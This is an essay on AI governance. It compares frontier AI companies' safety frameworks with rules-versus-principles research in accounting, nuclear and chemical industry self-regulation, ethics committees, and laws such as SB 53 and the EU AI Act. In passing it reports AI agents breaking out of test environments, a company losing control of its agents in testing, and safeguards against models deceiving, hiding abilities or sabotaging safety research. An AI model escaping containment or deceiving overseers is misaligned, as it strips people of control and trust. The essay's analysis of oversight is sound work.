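American accounting rules for leases used to contain bright lines, numerical limits that decided how a lease was treated. A company that leased an aircraft for at least 75 per cent of its useful life had to treat the lease like a purchase and show the debt on its balance sheet. If the aircraft was expected to last 20 years, the company could keep the debt off by signing a lease for 14 years and 11 months, as long as the total payments also stayed under a limit. An AI developer could do something similar by stopping a training run just short of the EU's computing threshold.

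Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley studied how common such behaviour was in *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions* (2002). They asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe clients' attempts to manipulate reported profits, and collected 515 examples. Managers tended to design transactions around precise standards, but when a standard was vague they more often left the transaction alone and argued for a convenient interpretation. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers matched their method to the standard in this way.

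Managers can game both precise and vague standards, and auditors often allow it. A precise rule gives a manager a better defence if she has complied with its wording, even when the rule's purpose is obvious. The figures cover only attempts that auditors at one firm noticed and remembered.

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers were asked how to classify a lease, some under a more precise standard and others under a less precise one. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, meaning the one that flattered the company's accounts. They also agreed with each other more, though one might expect vague wording to produce a wide range of answers.

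The researchers also varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. A strong committee led officers to report less aggressively under the precise standard but made no difference under the vague one. Perhaps officers under the vague standard were already careful because they couldn't defend their choices by pointing to a number, while those under the precise standard could, and needed someone to stop them. For an AI company, this would make a strong board more useful when the safety framework sets numerical thresholds than when it relies on judgement.

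One field study supports the same conclusion. *Principles versus rules based standards* (2024) examines a new American standard for recording revenue, which relies more on principles than the old rules did. It reports that the quality of accounts improved significantly after companies adopted the standard, though something else that changed at the same time may explain the improvement.

Financial officers, like the banks under the FSA, face outside enforcement, in their case from auditors, regulators and sometimes shareholders who sue. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) models the choice between the two kinds of standard mathematically. In the model, principles produce more relevant information but are harder to enforce, so their appeal depends partly on the penalties behind them. Nobody has run the experiment that matters most for AI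 companies, in which financial officers apply a vague standard knowing that no outsider will ever check.

### When companies mean what they promise

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked which companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations.

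Plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel think that a threat can undermine people's own motives for complying, so the best approach is to frequently inspect companies that volunteered. Plants with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through, which limits how far self-regulation can reform the worst performers.

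AI companies meet half of these conditions. Most wrote their frameworks without facing a specific threat, but for the first few years hardly anyone inspected them or their rivals. The comparison may be too favourable to them, because the plants were promising to obey a law that inspectors could enforce anyway, while the frameworks mostly go beyond what the law requires. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

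### How AI differs

| Code | Precision | Monitoring | Sanction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Detailed on procedures, open on results | Companies graded themselves; peer reviews from 1996 | Expulsion, unused when King and Lenox wrote | No gain on pollution, possibly a loss; probably fewer accidents early on |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Much the same | Independent certifiers checked management systems | Members had to obtain certification | No detectable further effect on emissions or accidents |
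| INPO | Detailed standards, applied by experienced staff | Inspection about every two years | Embarrassment, higher premiums, and a regulator that can close plants | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, though INPO's share is uncertain |
| FSA and Northern Rock | Broad principles alongside detailed rules | A regulator that paid too little attention | Legal powers, not used in time | The bank failed |
| Accounting standards for leases | Precise or vague, as the experimenters chose | Audit committees, strong or weak | Hypothetical in the experiments; auditors, regulators and courts in real life | Less aggressive reporting under the vague standard |

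AI has the advantage of fewer companies. INPO began with about fifty, while only twelve AI companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, so their chief executives could easily meet in one room. But in the 1980s most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so one could teach another how to run its reactor without losing customers. King and Lenox cite this lack of competition as one of Rees's reasons for INPO's success. AI companies sell similar products to the same people, and an engineer on loan from a competitor would learn a great deal that would be valuable to her employer.

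INPO's inspectors also knew what to look for. Engineers understood how a reactor core overheats, and they had learned from Three Mile Island which mistakes by operators and managers could lead to it. Kierans and colleagues, who favour the comparison with nuclear power, acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. A visiting team could check whether a company guards its model weights, seals off its training environments and monitors its agents, all of which went wrong somewhere in 2026. It would struggle much more to tell whether a new model could do something nobody had thought to test.

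Liability is probably the most important difference. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, requires every American reactor owner to help pay if an accident at any reactor costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. An owner's share could exceed $100 million for each reactor it owns, so it has a direct financial interest in the safety of even the worst-run plant in the country. The Act also caps total liability, so victims of a very large disaster might not recover everything.

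AI companies have no such arrangement. They share a reputation to some extent, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led Anthropic to go back through its own test runs. But if one company's model caused a disaster, its rivals would owe the victims nothing and might gain its customers. A legislature could change this more easily than the other two differences, since it could require AI companies to pay into a common fund long before anyone knows how to measure the danger of a model.

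## What happened in professions that decide case by case?

Doctors and scientists have often had to settle questions that no code answered, such as whether researchers may put a child too young to consent at risk. They usually gave these questions to a committee, which discussed one kind of case at a time. A few of these committees left good records, and researchers have tested how well some of the others work.

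### How people can agree without sharing principles

In 1974, after a series of scandals in medical research, the US Congress set up the national commission that Jonsen and Toulmin worked with. Congress asked it to recommend when researchers could experiment on people, including children and prisoners. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest included lawyers and theologians.

Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, recalls that the members came close to agreement on almost everything, including quite detailed recommendations, though outsiders had expected endless quarrels. This held as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. They began to disagree when they asked which principles justified their conclusions. In Toulmin's words, they "could not agree why they agreed", as Catholics gave Catholic reasons and humanists gave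 humanist ones.

Suppose the members all accept that researchers may weigh and measure healthy children if the parents consent, but may not infect a healthy child with hepatitis. A harder case is taking spinal fluid from a child with leukaemia for a study that won't help that child. This is riskier than weighing, but the child has been through the procedure before, and the study may help other children with the disease. A member who cares most about individual rights and one who cares most about the public benefit can both see why these facts matter. They may agree to allow the study without agreeing on a theory that covers every case.

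Jonsen and Toulmin drew on this experience in *The Abuse of Casuistry* to argue that people understand morality mainly through clear examples, such as an act of cruelty that even a small child can recognise. If they are right, people who disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe could still agree that a company should not release a particular model without better filters.

The commission's work was less harmonious than Toulmin's account suggests. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher on its staff, wrote most of the Belmont Report, its statement of principles. In *Children and Clinical Research*, Beauchamp (2006) recalls that for about a year the discussions repeatedly stalled over how much risk researchers could impose on children who would not benefit. The majority eventually allowed a minor increase over minimal risk, if the procedure resembled ones the children already knew and the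 study was likely to produce important knowledge about their condition. Two members dissented. One, the lawyer Robert Turtle, objected that children already disadvantaged by illness would have to bear an extra risk because of it. He and the majority were comparing the same cases, but they disagreed on a question of principle, whether benefits to other children could justify the risk.

The three principles in the Belmont Report (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) seem to have been vaguer than the recommendations they were supposed to support. In an interview for HHS, the US health department, Beauchamp described asking the commission's staff director what the principles meant. The director wasn't sure, doubted that the commission was either, and told Beauchamp it was his job to find out.

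### Who picks the clear cases?

The method goes wrong if people start from bad examples. The philosopher John Arras argued in 1991 that casuists risk repeating whatever their society already believes, because they take their settled cases from its practices. People's prejudices can also influence which cases they compare and how they describe them. If a company treats the release of its last model as the settled case, the next model will seem acceptable as long as it looks only slightly more dangerous. NASA's engineers made this mistake with the damaged O-rings.

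The Tuskegee syphilis study, one of the scandals that led to the commission, shows how badly a group can deliberate. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis in Alabama and kept them from effective treatment, even after penicillin became the standard cure. In 1969 a panel of experts considered whether to treat the men, and all but one member favoured continuing the study. It went on until a journalist exposed it in 1972. Near-unanimity among people with similar backgrounds is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The commission's agreement deserves more weight because its members had such different outlooks.

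A group can also agree on wording that hides a dispute. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, describes a later presidential commission that was divided over whether people have a right to health care. It settled on saying that society has an obligation to provide access, and critics complained that it had avoided the real question. In another example, a hospital committee spent two years discussing whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse life-saving blood transfusions. It never agreed on a policy and left the decision to patients and their doctors. An AI company needs to decide beforehand whether it will withhold a model if its reviewers deadlock.

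Deliberation can also end in a very precise rule. Benjamin recounts how a British committee of inquiry, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, dealt with research on human embryos. Some people thought embryos had the same moral status as adults, while others thought the medical benefits mattered more. The committee recommended allowing the research only for the first 14 days after fertilisation. Nobody's moral theory implied a limit of exactly 14 days, but scientists and inspectors can check whether research stays within it.

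Jonsen admits in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that telling people to balance several principles encourages those looking for an exception that suits them. The commission had wanted a permanent national board to interpret its principles and take on the hardest questions, but the government let that board lapse. Local committees had to work out most of the answers separately.

### One study and 31 ethics committees

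In the United States, a research ethics committee, or institutional review board, has to approve most studies involving people. When a study takes place at many hospitals, each hospital's committee has often reviewed it separately, so researchers can easily see how far committees agree.

*Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, 2003) compared the decisions of 31 committees on a single study of the genetics of cystic fibrosis. Some rated the risk as minimal and others as high. Seven gave the study a quick, "expedited" review and 24 sent it to the full committee, so two committees picked at random would have chosen different kinds of review 36 per cent of the time. The committees asked for between one and four consent forms. Ten did not require researchers to get the children's own agreement.

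Other researchers found much the same. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes a survey of 68 hospitals that had all considered the same study. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) follows an observational study through 43 clinics for military veterans.

| Who compared the committees | Number | How they treated the same study |
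|---|---|---|
| McWilliams and colleagues | 31 committees | 7 expedited reviews and 24 full reviews; risk rated from minimal to high |
| *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* | 68 hospitals | Mostly expedited; some exempted it and 17 per cent required a full review; approval took from 1 to 303 days |
| Green and colleagues | 43 clinics | 1 exemption, 10 expedited reviews, 31 full reviews and 1 rejection as too risky |

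Some of this variation may be reasonable, since hospitals serve different patients and work under different state laws. But the risk of giving a blood sample for a genetic study can hardly range from minimal to high between cities, so some of the committees must have been wrong. We can't tell from the comparison which ones, and agreement wouldn't have proved them right either, as the Tuskegee panel shows.

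The committees also all applied the same federal regulations, which define "minimal risk" and list the kinds of study that qualify for quick review. Their disagreement is therefore evidence against loosely worded rules as much as against judgement. Committees seldom publish their decisions, so a committee facing a difficult genetic study usually can't look up what thirty others decided. The national commission could compare each new case with those it had already discussed, which may be why its members found agreement easier.

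Since 2020 the US government has required most studies it funds at several American sites to use a single ethics committee. This prevents committees from reaching different decisions about the same study, but a single committee may make the same mistake at every site. Researchers have published dozens of studies of how long American committees take and how much they differ, but have hardly ever tested whether the committees make people safer.

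### Ethics consultants in intensive care

Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) ran a rare experiment on whether deliberation changes what happens to people. They studied 551 patients in the intensive care units of seven American hospitals. In each case, staff or relatives disagreed, or seemed likely to, about a question of values, such as whether to continue aggressive treatment. The researchers randomly assigned patients either to be offered an ethics consultation or to receive usual care. The consultant explained the ethical issues in plain language, considered the patient's prognosis and wishes, and helped the people involved agree or find another way to settle the dispute.

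The ethics consultations did not change how many patients died. According to Nanavaty, in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, patients who died in hospital had stayed an average of 8.7 days in the consultation group and 11.6 days in the other group. Those in the consultation group also spent about a day and a half less in intensive care and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) adds that outcomes for survivors did not change, and that at least 80 per cent of the staff, patients and relatives interviewed afterwards found the consultations helpful.

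This is good evidence that a skilled outsider can help people in a dispute to stop unhelpful treatment. The researchers counted treatment as unhelpful when the patient later died, though nobody at the bedside could have been certain of that outcome. Some families may have valued the extra days. But deaths didn't rise, as they should have if consultants had been pressing families to give up on patients who could have lived.

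The trial compared deliberation with expert help to deliberation mostly without it, so it provides little evidence on whether judgement works better than rules. The consultants used both, drawing on hospital policies, statutes and earlier court cases as well as the patient's circumstances. They also had no personal interest in whether treatment continued.

### What a written code adds

Writing standards down might help a profession whose deliberation is inconsistent, but the evidence for this is weak except where somebody enforces the standards.

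*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, is a meta-analysis that combines the results of some thirty years of research on why people make unethical decisions at work. Merely having a code of conduct made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for other influences, but employees did behave better where the organisation enforced its code. *Good apples in good barrels* reports that few studies had looked at enforcement, and that conscientious people respond to it more than others. Organisations that enforce their codes may also be better run in other ways, so enforcement may not fully explain the better behaviour.

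McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, changes what people decide. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company. Half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, and the other half read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, such as whether to copy an employer's data onto a personal drive to work at home. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the decisions.

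A modest effect could have been missed because the groups were small, and people answering a questionnaire had no reason to fear breaking the code. Both groups had also read that their employer cared about ethics. McNamara and colleagues mention several earlier experiments in other fields where people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, though other researchers found no effect.

One situation was based on Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Remembering a case seemed to influence students more than a list of principles did, as a casuist would hope, but these students may have been better informed or more scrupulous to begin with, and what they remembered may have been the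 penalties, which came to about $30 billion. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned Volkswagen, and 42 were willing to write the software.

### The surgical checklist

A surgical checklist is much more specific than a code of ethics. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check that they have given antibiotics, and talk through any difficulties they expect. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, complications fell from 11 per cent of operations to 7 per cent, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Thousands of other hospitals then adopted it.

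In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted one. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. If the fall in deaths was real, it would save about 60 people in every 100,000 operations, which is worthwhile but far smaller than the effect the first study had suggested.

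Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations from mid-2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted such figures. Dutch researchers found that staff at one hospital where the checklist was compulsory had fully completed it for only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, although staff may have skipped items more often in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

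The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit, because it had no control group and staff knew researchers were watching. Urbach and colleagues point out that the later studies with similarly large benefits added either team training or a much longer set of checks. Ontario required no training. A nurse can easily see whether the box for discussing the operation is ticked, but not whether the surgeon was listening. Anthropic's yearly procedural review will have the same difficulty with any step that requires people to think.

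### Recombinant DNA: from a meeting to a rulebook

Biologists studying recombinant DNA combined written rules with case-by-case judgement, and changed the balance as they learned more. In the early 1970s they discovered how to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, their colleagues did so.

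About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They sorted the experiments by estimated risk and matched each class with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the lab. They advised against a few experiments, including cloning genes from the most dangerous pathogens. An AI company's if-then commitments have roughly the same structure.

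In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this approach. Local committees oversaw ordinary work, and a national advisory committee considered new or especially hazardous experiments. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his after he used altered genes to treat two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

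Scientists also tested whether their fears were justified. For example, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and exempted most routine experiments within a few years. It also gave members of the public a bigger share of the seats on the national committee, which later reviewed gene therapy proposals one at a time. The NIH ended those individual reviews in 2019, when gene therapy had become less unusual.

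Critics of Asilomar point out that most of the participants wanted to do the experiments they were judging, and that the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The scientists' system also had an easier test because the dangers they worried about turned out to be small. Nobody found out whether they would have given up a promising line of research if the early results had been frightening.

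The national committee also depended on researchers to report what happened in a trial after it had reviewed the plans. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania that the committee had discussed in public. When the NIH then asked about similar trials, it learned of 691 serious medical problems among patients. Researchers had reported only 39 of them on time.

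### What AI companies have and lack

Deliberation seems to have worked best when the people deliberating saw many cases, recorded their reasons, had no stake in the answer and found out what happened afterwards. AI companies only partly meet these conditions.

A frontier company makes few major release decisions, so it builds precedents slowly. But it makes many smaller decisions, such as whether to exempt a customer from a filter or give an agent internet access. OpenAI's new safety reviews before each stage of training should produce more of them. A company could keep a file of these cases and consult it when a harder one arises, as the national commission did with its clearer cases.

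The companies record their reasons quite well. Even with redactions, Anthropic's Risk Reports give far more explanation than most hospital ethics committees publish. But the reasoning is mostly about the models at hand. The reports would be more useful as precedents if they also identified earlier decisions that supported the opposite conclusion.

AI companies are furthest from meeting the condition that decision-makers have no stake in the answer. Congress let people who did research on human subjects hold at most five of the national commission's eleven seats, so they could not outvote the other members. Nothing similar applies to the executives who decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent, but it can't stop a release.

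In Toulmin's account of early Rome, the priests who judged disputes did not have to give reasons, because the city was small and its people shared the same customs and trusted the priests to be impartial. As the city grew, it appointed junior judges whom people trusted less, and written rules became more important. Colleagues at an AI company may trust each other as the early Romans trusted their priests, but the people outside the company who bear the risk have much less reason to trust them.

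AI companies get quick feedback on some of their judgements. They learn within days if users get past a filter, and sometimes within hours if an agent breaks out of a test environment. But they get very little feedback on whether they have judged the risk of a catastrophe correctly. Suppose a company's standards are so lax that each model it releases has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. It would still have about a 95 per cent chance of releasing five models without one, and its staff might take this as proof of their good judgement.

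A company could get a different kind of feedback by copying the method used in research on ethics committees. It could give the same test results to two groups of reviewers, ideally with one from outside, and publish how often they disagreed. METR did something like this informally when it reviewed Anthropic's August report and was less sure than the company that the models were below the automated-research threshold. From such a disagreement, the people deciding can learn that the case is closer than it looks from inside the company, though not who is right.

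## Who could enforce a framework that began as a promise?

A company can publish a reviewer's disagreement and then do what it had planned anyway. Stopping it requires the knowledge to see a problem and the power to act on it, and few people have both. A safety researcher may see the test results on the day they arrive but have no authority over the release, while a judge can order the company to stop but may not hear of the problem until years later.

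Some enforcers can only check whether a company followed the wording of its framework, while others can judge whether its decision was good. That ability matters more when the wording is open-ended.

### Officers, staff and directors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can see nearly everything, including failed tests and unreleased models. They can object to a weak assessment before anyone acts on it, so they can enforce good judgement as well as the framework's wording. But they work alongside the executives whose plans they would delay, and OpenAI's leadership may reject the group's advice.

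Other employees can tell someone outside the company, though they can lose a lot by doing so. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's Senate Bill 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general either a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

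An employee can therefore report a dangerous decision that breaks no promise, though she needs reasonable grounds to believe the danger is that serious. An engineer on another team who comes across the same evidence must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A board has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors used it on 17 November 2023, saying that Sam Altman had not been consistently candid with them. They explained their decision so little that hardly anyone took their side. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the company agreed to take Altman back and replace most of the board.

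Shareholders can sue directors, mostly for failing to oversee the company at all. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. The court would have been much less willing to fault directors for a system that existed but worked badly.

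Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Now that its shares trade publicly, Delaware law lets shareholders sue over that duty if they together own $2 million of stock, a small stake in such a large company. But the directors meet the duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a sensible person could have approved it, so a suit could succeed over neglect but not over an ordinary mistake.

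### The White House accord and the choice of auditor

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and a separate internal team that checks whether the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also check the controls. An independent committee of the board should read both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

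Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of supervision. It also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor should test and whether anyone will publish the results. A company could hire a friendly firm, give it a narrow assignment, keep the report private and still claim to have complied.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that letting companies choose their own auditors is a serious weakness. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, considers this choice an advantage because it avoids a government licensing system.

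Many factories in Gujarat had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year study of 473 factories. The researchers put about half of them under a different system, assigning each factory an auditor at random and paying the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

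Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts.

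The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories. The factories also answered to a regulator that could close them down. The work of reviewers of AI safety is harder to check, because nobody can measure the strength of a safety argument the way an engineer measures smoke, although a second team could rerun the tests behind it. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so choosing one at random would make little difference yet. It would be easier to copy the use of a central fund to pay reviewers and repeat checks on their work.

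### Suing over a broken promise

The Cato commentary also reports an argument that the companies gave the government some power over them by making their promises public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against companies that deceive them. It has long done this with privacy policies, including many that no federal law required. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so the penalty came only after Facebook had broken a formal order.

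To use this power against an AI company, the FTC would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. This would be fairly easy if a company promised to test a model every three months and ran no tests, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had not "sufficiently minimized" a risk. The FTC could therefore enforce a framework's wording, but mainly where it is precise.

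The Cato Institute worries that the government's powers are unclear. Nobody has settled which agency would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a good audit would protect the company from a lawsuit. This uncertainty could let an administration punish companies it dislikes with little need to justify itself.

California has already tried something similar under state law. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

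According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so a defendant would owe $1 million only after 400 proven violations. The requested order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines. No court had ruled on either claim when the article appeared.

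The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI promised. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, so the court would have to consider whether the company's judgement was reasonable. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the break-in.

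Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions when the company says it lost control of its agents during testing. A company that had investigated less would have had less to disclose. If candour mainly leads to lawsuits, other companies may decide to keep fewer records.

### Negligence and the customs of an industry

Bonta's office called the break-in "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Foreseeability is also central to negligence, which lets people sue for harm that a company carelessly caused. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the *T.J. Hooper* decision, later expressed the test as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

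B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a better filter costs $10 million and would reduce the chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point. It would then prevent an expected loss of $50 million, so the company should install it whether or not its framework requires it.

The Cato Institute suggests that courts might treat the accord as the custom of the industry and apply it to companies that never signed. This would help against a newcomer with no auditor. But in most fields a defendant can't escape liability just by following custom. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* lost because Judge Hand thought a whole industry might lag behind what reasonable care required. Medicine is the main exception, since courts have traditionally let doctors' usual practice set the standard.

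Many American courts also give limited weight to a company's own safety rules. They let a jury hear that a defendant broke its rules but don't treat this as proof of negligence, because they don't want to punish companies for setting themselves a higher standard than the law does.

Suing for negligence comes closer than any other route through the courts to enforcing good judgement, but somebody has to be hurt first and then trace the harm to a particular company. The threat of a lawsuit also deters less as the harm grows, because managers know in advance that the company can't pay more than it has. A company with $50 billion in assets that causes $500 billion in damage can pay for only a tenth of it.

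### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

Legislators have started to require frameworks before anyone is harmed. California's Senate Bill 53 applies in full to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside evaluators, but leaves most of the content to the company.

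| Law | Main duty | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Write, publish and comply with a framework; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Write, publish and comply with a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
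| EU AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; companies that sign the code of practice also agree to write and implement a framework | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

Illinois' Senate Bill 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which could reveal breaches that no employee or campaign group had noticed.

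These laws give officials very different powers. In California, companies send the state's emergency services office incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties. He can do so if a company departs from its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it, but the Act doesn't let him penalise a company because its framework is too weak.

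New York nearly went further. The version of the Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that open-ended standard to a company's decision to release a model. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the prohibition and brought the Act close to California's.

The EU can examine a company's judgement more directly because the duty to mitigate risk comes from the Act, not the company. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and restrict or recall it. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. How well this works will depend on whether the Commission has enough experts to challenge a company's account of its own model.

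### What did OpenAI's framework require for GPT-5.3-Codex?

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 within six weeks of the Act taking effect. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI didn't consider the results conclusive, but it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High threshold, so it treated the model as High.

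Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes the disagreement that followed. For models with High cyber risk, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against deceiving people, hiding abilities or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this.

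Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That seems right, because a promise doesn't bind a company very much if the company can decide what it means on the day it releases the product. OpenAI's reading does have some logic, since a deceptive model is less dangerous if it can't act alone for long.

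The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the break-in at Hugging Face had again led safety experts to question whether OpenAI had followed this part of its framework. Bonta's November suit over the break-in relied on older, broader laws.

In September the Midas Project made a simpler complaint, reported in Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, under which it rates each new model from one to three in four risk categories. The Midas Project could find no ratings for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. One of the categories is loss of control, for which the Preparedness Framework apparently has no separate assessment.

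OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its work on the most serious risks, while the newer document explained how this work met regulatory requirements. But if a company has two frameworks, someone has to decide which one it must comply with. Without the ratings, outsiders can't tell whether Astra's safeguards were the ones OpenAI had promised for a model at that level of risk.

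### Does the law reward vague promises?

A company with a duty to follow its own framework has a reason to write it vaguely. Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months and another promises to do so "regularly". If both take three months and three days, as Anthropic once did, only the first has clearly broken its promise and risks a fine. Its lawyers will probably suggest "regularly" for the next version, and SB 53 allows the change as long as the company publishes its reasons.

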